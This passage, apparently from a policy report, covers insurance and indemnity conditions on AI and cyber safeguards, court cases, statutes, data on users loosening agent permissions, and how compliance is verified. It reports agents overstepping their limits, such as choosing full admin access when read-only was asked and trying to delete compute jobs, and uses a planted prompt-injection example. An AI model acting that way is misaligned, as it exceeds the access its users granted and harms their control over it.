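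Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers said its investigation found that multi-factor login protected the company's firewall but not the server or anything else. Travelers refused the claim and in July asked a federal court to rescind the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) said this may have been one of the first court filings of its kind.

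ICS gave up within two months. Insurance Journal reported that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its start, with each side paying its own legal costs. Illinois law allows an insurer to rescind a policy if a false written statement materially affected its decision to accept the risk, even if the statement had nothing to do with the loss.

In December 2020, hackers broke into ICS's systems with an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about the attack when it applied for insurance and said it had since improved its security. Despite the attack and the attestation it signed, ICS did not protect its server. The case ended by agreement, so nobody established whether ICS had lied or misunderstood the question. A retailer that filters messages on its website but not in its email could end up in a similar dispute, depending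 on how the application form was worded.

### A hospital group that said its settings were secure

Cottage Health runs hospitals in southern California. For about eight weeks in late 2013, anyone on the internet could access the records of some 32,500 patients. Patients sued, and the insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.125 million settlement. It also paid more than $168,000 in defence costs and more than $860,000 for the response to the breach. It reserved the right to reclaim these payments, which came to over $5.1 million, and then sued Cottage to recover them.

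Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) gives the insurer's side. Cottage had said on its application that it replaced factory default settings and installed security patches within 30 days. Columbia alleged that a default setting had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system was first installed, and that some of the software was so old that nobody still made patches for it.

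Columbia relied on three parts of the policy. The first excluded losses "in any way involving" a failure to continuously implement the controls described in the application, which requires only a loose connection between the lapse and the loss. The second made maintaining those controls a condition of cover, which seems to let Columbia refuse a claim over any breach, even one unrelated to the loss. The third let Columbia cancel the whole policy over a false application. An insurer that uses all three can act whether the safeguard never existed or the customer switched it off later.

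The exclusion did not apply if an employee bypassed a control carelessly, or deliberately but without the company's authorisation. Under such wording, the retailer would stay covered if an engineer switched off the filter in December on their own initiative, but not if a manager had approved it. That protects a business from its staff, but gives managers a reason not to ask what the engineers are doing. The exclusion also did not apply if Cottage replaced a control with one at least as effective. A merchant that replaced human approval of refunds with a hard cap could rely on this exception if it could show that the cap worked as well.

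The courts ruled on procedure. A federal judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration first. The ruling did not address whether the exclusion was acceptable (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May. The court then paused that suit in favour of a parallel case in state court, according to *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017). In September 2017, nearly four years after the breach, Columbia was still arguing against the pause (Mealey's, 2017).

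### A city that knew it did not comply

On 25 February 2024, attackers disabled about 80 percent of the computer network of Hamilton, Ontario. They demanded about C$18.5 million, which the city refused to pay. By July 2025 the city had spent C$18.3 million on response and recovery. Its insurance policy did not cover losses whose root cause was missing multi-factor login, and the insurer refused the claim on that ground. CP24 (2025) reported that an outside review commissioned by the city found the refusal consistent with the policy. The city took no legal action.

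The refused claim was for C$5 million, according to the local broadcaster CHCH, although many headlines gave the cost of the refusal as the whole C$18.3 million. Even if the insurer had paid the claim in full, Hamilton would have been left with about C$13.3 million in costs. The city already had a strong financial reason to install multi-factor login, and the insurance condition added only modestly to it.

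Hamilton is the clearest example of a condition that was known but not met in time. *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (Global News, 2025) reports that a staff member told councillors the insurer had asked for multi-factor login in late 2022. Councillor Brad Clark said the city had "full knowledge" in 2023 that it did not comply, and complained that staff had not told the council. Much as with the retailer's engineer and finance director, the people who knew about the gap were not the ones who would have to explain the bill to voters.

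The city has since strengthened its controls and renewed its insurance. The refusal may have contributed, but the attack, which wiped out the fire department's record system, would probably have led to the same changes on its own.

### How often insurers refuse

Three disputes in a decade could mean that insurers rarely refuse claims or that refusals rarely become public. For example, ten lawsuits over missing safeguards could result from 20 refused claims, if half the customers sued, or from 1,000, if one in a hundred did. The retailer's chance of losing its cover would be very different in the two cases. Calculating that chance would also require the number of customers who made a claim after breaking a condition, including those whom the insurer paid without noticing the breach.

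Most refusals never become public. A small firm may accept the insurer's refusal because a lawsuit would cost more than the claim is worth. Other firms settle confidentially, or arbitrate because the policy requires it. The public learned about Hamilton's refused claim because a city has to explain its spending to elected councillors, while a private company with the same policy could have kept quiet.

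The cases that reach a judge are also unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people mostly litigate when the outcome is uncertain, because they settle clear cases. If so, the share of lawsuits that insurers win is a poor measure of how strong their position is in an ordinary claim. An insurer that wins half its court cases might still be clearly entitled to refuse nine out of ten of the claims it refuses. Insurers' claims files would give a much better count if regulators required insurers to report refusals by reason.

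### Disputes that involve AI

As of early December 2026, no public dispute involved a developer refusing an indemnity, or an insurer refusing an AI claim, because a safeguard was off. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, in which the law firm Shumaker warns businesses about denied claims, doesn't mention one.

The closest cases were not about a deployer's safeguards. In February 2026 an insurer asked a court in Nebraska to release it from defending a hotel company against a discrimination suit, after spending more than $1.5 million. According to Romero, in *Insurer sues to drop $1.5 million defense over AI-generated email flood*, the insurer said the company had broken its duty to cooperate by swamping the lawyers with AI-written emails. *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026) begins with a case in which a court ordered the health insurer UnitedHealth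 to hand over information about its own use of AI.

A ruling on whether insurers had to defend Meta against lawsuits over its social media products may be more relevant. General liability policies usually cover accidents, and according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the court held that the harm was not an accident because Meta had intended the design choices that led to it. The firm criticises this reasoning, but Shumaker expects insurers to use the same argument about deliberate uses of AI. If courts accept it, a retailer that knowingly weakened its filter to increase sales could lose cover under a policy that does not mention filters.

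Courts also tend to interpret policies in favour of policyholders. They read exclusions narrowly, and Policyholder Pulse notes that they have found cover where the injury could have occurred without the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit mixes covered and excluded claims, the insurer must generally defend all of it. For example, if a shopper sued the retailer both over the agent's leak and over an employee who posted the same address online, an insurer with an AI exclusion would probably still have to pay the lawyers for the entire case. In a modest privacy claim, legal fees can be most of the cost.

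### Statutes that soften a broken condition

The UK's Insurance Act 2015 abolished the rule in *De Hahn v Hartley*, under which a shipowner permanently lost his cover over a brief shortage of crew. Under section 10, breaking an insurance warranty only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies the breach. A retailer that turned its filter off from 3 to 10 December would be covered for an attack on 15 December.

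The business would not be covered for a later loss "attributable to something happening" during the lapse. If a stranger planted a malicious instruction in an order record on 5 December, during the lapse, and the agent obeyed it on 15 December, the insurer could refuse to pay.

Section 11 covers terms aimed at a particular kind of loss, place or time. It protects a policyholder who breaks such a term if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. This protection may depend on how the insurer divides up its conditions. In *MOK Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), a dispute over a cargo of petrol, an English judge suggested that courts should ask what difference it would have made to comply with the whole term, not only the part the policyholder broke. If a single term required both the filter and human approval, a retailer that had dropped only approval might lose cover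 for a leak that approval could not have prevented. The comment did not decide the case, so another judge could disagree.

Businesses can sign away the protection of both sections if the insurer makes the harsher term clear and draws it to their attention before the contract is made. An AI insurer could therefore restore the any-breach rule in Britain, but it would have to tell the retailer. That would at least deal with the problem of deployers who have never heard of the condition. Business customers can't sign away section 9, which stops insurers from using one general clause to turn every answer on an application into a warranty.

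In the United States, the answer depends on the state. The table applies five laws to the retailer's claim from the first section, in which the agent leaked an address while human approval was off and the filter was on.

| Law | When a broken condition defeats a claim | The retailer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Insurance Act 2015 | The loss arose during the lapse, unless the policyholder shows that the lapse could not have increased the risk of it | Probably covered, if approval was a separate term |
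| Nebraska | The breach existed at the time of the loss and contributed to it | Covered |
| Iowa | The policyholder can't show that the breach did not contribute | Covered, if the retailer can prove how the leak happened |
| Wisconsin | The breach existed at the time of the loss and either increased the risk or contributed to the loss | Depends on which risk the court considers |
| New York | The breach materially increased the risk of the kind of loss that the condition was about | Probably covered, if the policy treats privacy claims as a separate kind of loss |

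Insurers can try to get around these laws by arguing that a clause defines what the policy covers and so isn't a condition, or by challenging the answers on the application, as Travelers did. In Wisconsin, an insurer that relied on a false answer may be able to rescind the policy if the answer was material to its decision, even if the falsehood played no part in the loss. The retailer may therefore be better protected if it answers truthfully and later drops a safeguard than if it overstates the safeguard when it applies.

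None of these statutes was written for a developer's indemnity, which is normally an ordinary commercial contract. Microsoft can therefore require every relevant safeguard to have been in place, including ones that would have made no difference. An American court might excuse a minor failure if the customer would otherwise suffer a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the deal. Microsoft would have a good argument that its list of safeguards was material.

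### "Warranty void if removed"

The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a US law from 1975, generally forbids a company to make a consumer warranty conditional on the buyer using a particular brand of part or service, unless the company provides it free. The company can still refuse to pay for damage if it proves that another firm's part or repair caused it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, wrote to six companies in 2018 about warranties that appeared to require customers to use the companies' own parts or repair services. In July 2024 its staff sent letters to eight more. Some sold air purifiers or treadmills, and others made computer parts and warned owners, on stickers over the screws, that removing the stickers would void the warranty.

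The FTC is concerned that such notices discourage people from opening or repairing what they own, even when the company could not lawfully refuse their claim. If the FTC is right, an unenforceable condition can still change behaviour if the customer believes it. But the letters are not evidence of how many owners obeyed the stickers, and a business with a lawyer is less likely to be misled than an individual consumer.

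The act covers goods that people normally buy for personal or household use, so it doesn't help a retailer that rents a model. Even for a household robot, it would probably let the maker require the owner to leave the built-in safety software on, because that software comes with the product and the owner doesn't have to buy anything else.

### Paying the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 comes close to setting a condition about AI safeguards. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures. Section 4 deals with owners who tamper with the software or neglect it.

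The insurer may exclude or limit its payment to an insured person if the accident was a direct result of a software alteration that the policy prohibits, made by that person or with their knowledge. It may do the same if the accident was a direct result of a failure to install an update that the person knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the car would be unsafe without it. If the insured person didn't take out the policy, as with a spouse, the insurer may rely on a prohibited alteration only if that person knew that the policy prohibited it.

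A pedestrian who isn't a party to the policy still gets paid, and the insurer can then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows. A similar law for AI agents would make the retailer's insurer compensate the shopper whose address leaked, then let it pursue the retailer for switching off the filter. An insurer might enforce a condition more readily if doing so didn't leave a victim unpaid. The risk of leaving victims unpaid was one reason Michigan officials were reluctant to refuse tank owners' claims. But under such a law, the threat of recovery wouldn't deter a retailer with no money, and the insurer would have to charge all its customers for the sums it failed to recover.

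The British scheme has not yet been tested on any scale. The government has planned to have its full system for authorising self-driving vehicles in place in the second half of 2027.

### When the deployer is liable at all

An indemnity is worth something only if the deployer might otherwise have to pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that deployers often will, at least when their chatbots mislead their customers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. For other harms, lawmakers are moving some of the liability towards developers, and the deployer's share may depend on what it did to the product.

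The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data, but not a breach of privacy alone. If a photo service's agent wiped a customer's family album, the directive would cover the loss. If the retailer's agent gave out a shopper's address, the shopper would have to rely on other laws, chiefly the EU's data protection regulation. Under that regulation, the retailer itself is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

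A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Turning off a filter through a switch that the developer provides probably doesn't qualify, because the developer must have foreseen it. Retraining a model so that its safety rules no longer work might qualify. The business can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed.

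This gives deployers a reason, independent of any insurer, to leave some safeguards alone. Under the directive, a developer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, so a clause making the customer solely responsible for its agent determines, at most, which of the two companies finally bears the cost. A retailer that builds its own agent around a rented model may count as the agent's manufacturer even without such a clause.

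The EU's AI Act regulates deployers directly, but mainly in "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. These deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most such uses. A refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so the act does not oblige the retailer to keep human approval on.

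In the United States, AI liability is still mostly a matter of state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI products. A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

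The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Deployers might then have less need for an indemnity, because victims could sue the developer directly. The effect would depend largely on whether an action still counted as unintended after the deployer had switched off the safeguard meant to stop it.

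## How businesses deploying AI treat safeguards

People who use AI agents often loosen the agents' safeguards, at least in the cases where someone has measured this. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, it asked by default for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, much as the retailer's agent waits for staff approval before sending a large refund. Users could choose to let it run without asking.

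### How often people let an agent act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something went wrong. That may be right, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

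By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests they read plans more critically than single commands.

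Anthropic then tested whether people read the requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

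Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The retailer's staff would probably catch more than 14 percent, because they are approving refunds of the shop's own money. The fall during a session is more worrying, because a refund desk in December handles far more than 50 requests.

The new default also creates a problem for anyone who writes insurance conditions. From 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans started in auto mode unless the customer had already chosen another mode. A customer whose insurance policy required a person to approve each action could have broken that condition without changing any settings. Anthropic initially excluded enterprise accounts to give their administrators time to review the change.

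These figures describe individual users, some of them probably working on hobby projects, whereas a business can make the choice for its staff. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic's indemnity has no safeguard clause, so Claude Code users did not risk losing an indemnity by switching off approval. The figures are therefore a useful baseline for how people behave when no indemnity depends on keeping safeguards on.

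Anthropic has less detailed data on the agents that other businesses build on its models. In February it analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

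### What businesses report about their safeguards

Businesses that built agents in 2025 mostly limited how much the agents did without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents that dealt with outsiders had the tightest limits, including mandatory human approval at critical steps.

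Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and technology companies including Amazon, Google and IBM funded the study. It also left out abandoned projects, so it describes only teams that got an agent into use. The limits have probably loosened since the study, because newer models can work for hours without help.

IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM pays for, is much less reassuring. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application. Of those, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for AI, such as limits on who can use a model and what data it can reach (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). In the previous edition, which covered 600 organisations,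 the figure was 97 percent (IBM, 2025).

The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common access controls were overall. Across all 602 organisations, 40 percent said they used them on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about 4 percent of the organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with about 32 percent of those without. Access controls alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Organisations without them probably neglect other protections too, and a manager whose AI system has just been attacked is more likely to say that its controls were not "proper".

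Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the two editions on the six AI controls that both measured.

| Control | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
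| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

Each edition surveys a different set of organisations, so the table doesn't show that any single business dropped a control. As Emerging Europe points out, the sample isn't random, the answers are self-reported, and IBM sells the kinds of security products that its findings favour. The researchers also thought their sample leaned towards organisations with mature security, in which case the typical business may do worse. None of the six controls is a filter or a person approving an agent's actions, so a company could have all six and still run its refund agent without a filter.

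### Incidents and near misses

Anthropic has described three near misses at the company, where auto mode had replaced human approval as the default. In the first, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, it tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of computing work and delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped all three.

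Anthropic mentions no insurance or indemnity in these accounts. Either would have mattered only if the published report had harmed someone outside the company, since the lost training jobs would have been Anthropic's own loss. A business that had similar accidents would have good reason to keep a safeguard on, regardless of what its contracts required.

Human approval can also fail while it is switched on. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap. But a business using manual approval could truthfully have told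 an insurer that a person approved its agent's actions.

Insurers may also be asking for the wrong safeguards. Standard cyber controls, such as multi-factor login and patching, don't check whether an AI agent's answers are accurate. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* on a review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. The review was by Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. She found no standard cyber control that would have helped in 329 of the incidents, and controls that would have partly helped in the other 28.

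IBM's findings seem to contradict this, because the most common causes of AI breaches in its study were familiar security problems: compromised connections or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services. But IBM counted only security breaches, while Kenneally also counted harmful answers and biased decisions. An insurer that adds AI cover to a cyber policy and keeps the old conditions might therefore prevent some security breaches at the retailer but not bad advice from the retailer's AI agent.

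### Why people loosen or keep safeguards

Software workers complain most vividly about delay. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said approving each step defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

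According to Anthropic, the business software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests and moving towards bypassing them altogether. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were false alarms.

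People are more careful, however, when the possible damage is greater. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Only 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The respondents were volunteers recruited through industry contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

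Some users don't know what they have allowed their agents to do. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agent's behaviour only partly or not at all, and one had approved an action and then seen the agent do something else. Survey respondents were more confident, and 73 percent claimed full understanding, but 63 percent sometimes doubted that agents did what they claimed to do.

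The teams that Pan and colleagues studied kept a person involved mainly because agents make mistakes. When asked about their top priority in development, 38 percent chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent chose governance. However, existing security and compliance requirements restricted what the agent could do, or where the team could use it, in five of the 20 cases. Experience of harm may also matter. More than half of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, though they may not follow through.

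Neither Salerno and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues set out to study insurance or indemnities, so their results can't show whether fear of losing cover plays a part. The nearest figure comes from a cyber insurance survey by Delinea, in which about 45 percent of respondents acknowledged that failing to put required controls in place could invalidate their policy, according to CFOtech. The survey is weak evidence, because Delinea sells login security and the cyber insurance specialists at Assured wrote in *Delinea Report Claims Cyber Insurance Premiums Soar and Controls Tighten* (2025) that little of it matched their experience.

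Another reason cyber insurance customers leave their insurers' free services unused may be that they do not know about them. The Geneva Association cites a survey in which 32.5 percent of respondents did not know of any such services in their policy. Kenneally told Hinton that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it, which seems plausible, although she gave no figure.

### Whether deployers know their indemnity's conditions

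Some deployers know that their indemnity depends on a filter. The clearest examples concern GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a setting that blocks suggestions matching publicly available code, which someone else may own the copyright to. The University of Illinois' *Security and Privacy Resources for GitHub Copilot* tells the university's developers that GitHub's indemnity applies to unmodified suggestions when this setting is on. Equal Experts' *GitHub Copilot for Business*, a guide for British government users, gives the same condition.

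Programmers may not be told that the indemnity depends on the filter. Defra's *GitHub Copilot for Business*, a summary from Britain's environment department, lists the filter among Copilot's privacy controls and doesn't mention the indemnity. It adds that an organisation can fix its privacy settings so that individual users can't override them. A programmer there could therefore comply with the condition without knowing about it, as long as an administrator had locked the filter on.

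Microsoft and GitHub give inconsistent accounts of when GitHub Copilot's indemnity applies. Microsoft's training page, *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, tells administrators they must block suggestions that match public code for the indemnity to apply. But GitHub has extended the indemnity to business customers who allow matching code, provided they comply with any licence that Copilot cites. An administrator who relied on the training page would keep a stricter setting than GitHub requires.

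The lawyer Kate Downing foresaw this difficulty in early 2024, when these indemnities were new. She told Runtime, in *AI vendors promised indemnification against lawsuits. The details are messy*, that the vendors were creating a legal standard for "non-lawyers to know about and apply". The guides show that some organisations passed the standard on to their engineers, but not that anybody changed a setting as a result.

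### The missing test

No published study measures whether deployers turned on an AI safeguard, or left it on, because an indemnity or insurance policy required it. Anthropic's counts of its users' settings show that developers already hold much of the data such a study would need.

GitHub's change offers one way to test whether indemnity conditions keep safeguards on. If some businesses blocked matching code because of the old condition, some of them should have stopped once they could allow it and stay indemnified. Simply counting the businesses that blocked it before and after the change would mislead, because GitHub announced the new terms together with a feature that shows where matching code comes from, which makes allowing it more attractive to everybody. Individual subscribers could serve as a comparison group, because they could also use the feature but the indemnity comes with the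 business plans.

Suppose the share of businesses blocking matches fell from 80 to 65 percent, while the share of individuals doing so fell from 40 to 30 percent. A researcher could attribute about 10 points of the fall among businesses to the feature. The remaining 5 points would be an estimate of the share of businesses that had blocked matches only to stay indemnified. This assumes that the feature appealed equally to both groups, which the researcher could partly check by comparing small firms with individuals who use Copilot for paid work.

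New requirements would allow a similar test in the other direction. Microsoft lists the safeguards customers must use to qualify for its copyright indemnity, with an effective date for each. A researcher could track how many customers turn on a newly required filter between the announcement and that date, and compare them with customers whose products don't require it. A general fear of attacks would not easily explain a surge just before the deadline. The test would work only if Microsoft didn't change the filter's default setting during that period.

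An experiment would give the clearest answer. A developer could send a reminder to 2,000 business customers who had switched off a filter that their indemnity requires. Half, chosen at random, would read only that the filter reduces the risk of copyright claims. The other half would also read that their indemnity depends on having the filter on. If 10 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second turned the filter on, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The developer could send the full message to everyone a few weeks later, so no customer would stay uninformed for long.

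Researchers could use renewal dates to test whether insurance conditions affect safeguards, because these dates fall throughout the year and most businesses fixed them long before they used AI. When an insurer adds a filter condition to its policies, customers who renew in January face it six months before those who renew in July. Comparing the two groups' settings in the spring would show whether the condition had an effect. Following the January group for the rest of the year would show whether the effect lasted, or whether businesses turned the filter on when they applied and off again when it started to block orders.

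## Whether anyone can check that a safeguard was on

A condition that requires a filter to stay on has little effect unless someone can establish when the filter was on. An insurer needs to know this to refuse a claim because of a lapse, and a retailer needs to know it to prove there was no lapse. A researcher also needs to know it to compare businesses' settings before and after a renewal date.

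### Statements, scans and documents

The cheapest check is to have the policyholder sign a statement that the safeguard was on. Any insurer can do this at almost no cost, but the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Trout and colleagues write that policyholders often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. The threat of rescinding the policy discourages false answers only if the insurer has some other way to learn the truth.

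An insurer can also test the system from outside. Automated scans can assess an applicant for cyber insurance in minutes, which has helped insurers cover more small and medium-sized firms. If the refund agent obeys a malicious test message from the insurer, the filter was off or failed. A refusal doesn't show that the filter was on, because the model may have rejected the message without it.

A scan also shows only what was happening at that moment. If the retailer turns its filter off for one week in December, a scan on one random day that month has about a 23 percent chance of detecting the lapse. The insurer would need to scan every few days to be confident of catching it.

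After a claim, the insurer or developer can ask for documents, such as exported settings, test reports and conversation logs. This costs less than watching every customer, because few customers make claims. If the logs still contain the malicious message, an investigator can send it through the filter again to see whether the filter would have blocked it. The causation rule depends on the answer, which scans can't provide. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar test for faulty answers, in which the investigator reruns the request on the bare model to see whether the model or the business's own set-up caused the fault. Both tests require the version that was running at the time, which the developer may have replaced.

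Documents can be unreliable because the retailer created and stored them, and may have had weeks to change or lose them. A screenshot taken in February shows only the settings at that time. Some evidence may also be outside the retailer's control. If the agent followed an instruction hidden on another company's web page, that page may have since changed or disappeared.

### What the developer can see

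A developer that runs the filter on its own computers has a better record, because the retailer can't edit it. Looking up a setting also takes the developer little effort. But the developer can't see everything. Under Microsoft's copyright conditions, for example, the required filters are part of Microsoft's service, so Microsoft can tell whether they were on if it keeps a history of the settings. The customer, though, writes the system instruction and the test report, and Microsoft has to ask for the report when a claim arrives.

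| What someone wants to check | Developer that hosts the model | Developer of a downloadable model | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's filter was on | Yes, with a history of settings | No | Only if the developer or deployer shares the record |
| The deployer's own instructions were in place | Only if it stores requests and may read them | No | Only if the deployer shares them |
| A person approved the action | Sometimes, from the pattern of the agent's actions | No | Only from shared logs |
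| The person read the request | No | No | Only by testing the reviewers |

A business that downloads a model runs it on computers it controls. The business can remove the filter or retrain the model, and the developer normally receives no data about either. A developer that offered a conditional indemnity for such a model would have to rely on statements, documents and audits.

Even a developer with good records has a conflict of interest if it has promised an indemnity, because it saves money when those records show that the filter was off. The retailer would be wise to keep its own dated copy of the settings.

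Privacy terms further limit what the developer can check. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. If the agent leaked an address on 10 December, OpenAI would normally have deleted the log by mid-January, perhaps before the shopper had found a lawyer. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not retain those customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them.

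Microsoft has a similar arrangement for eligible customers with highly sensitive data, and warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. Automated checks can still run on each request, but Microsoft then discards the content. The businesses whose leaks would do the most damage may therefore leave the fewest records with the developer.

However, a record of settings doesn't have to contain any content. A Microsoft support page explains that customers who have turned off content logging can confirm that it is off by reading a property of their account. A cloud company could similarly record that a customer switched off its jailbreak filter at 9:14 on 3 December without keeping any shoppers' messages. It would need to store each change with its date.

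### How carmakers check engine software

Carmakers already check whether customers have altered a product's software before they pay for repairs. Some owners install different engine software to get more power, which can weaken built-in protections against poor fuel and overheating. General Motors' *Identifying Non-GM (Aftermarket) Engine Calibrations for Gasoline Engines* (2025) tells dealers to read the software's verification numbers before repairing or replacing an engine under warranty, and the numbers must exactly match the company's records.

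On some models, the dealer can also read a history of earlier software. So an owner who restores the original version before visiting the dealer may still be caught, and General Motors may then block the remaining warranty on the engine and drivetrain. An insurer usually has no such history to read for the retailer's filter.

Audi's *Automatic detection of unauthorized chip tuning (TD1 warranty key)* (2021) describes a check that runs in the background whenever a dealer connects the diagnostic equipment. If the check finds altered software, it adds a warranty code that nobody can add or remove by hand, including a mechanic who wants to help the owner. Audi acknowledges that the check doesn't catch every altered car.

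These bulletins are good evidence that a seller can check a condition cheaply when the customer has to bring in the product, but much weaker evidence that checking deters anyone. General Motors reports finding more and more failures caused by altered software, so many owners evidently take the risk or don't know about it. A check on a downloaded AI model would also be easier to cheat, because the retailer could show the inspector an unaltered copy and run an altered one.

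### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

An independent auditor can examine what the developer's records leave out, such as the retailer's own instructions and the work of its staff. But the retailer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to pay for an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. Half of the factories, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to the other half at random and paid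 them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit at only 7 percent of factories, while the colleges' readings exceeded it at 59 percent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Some auditors probably took no measurements. Factories paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.

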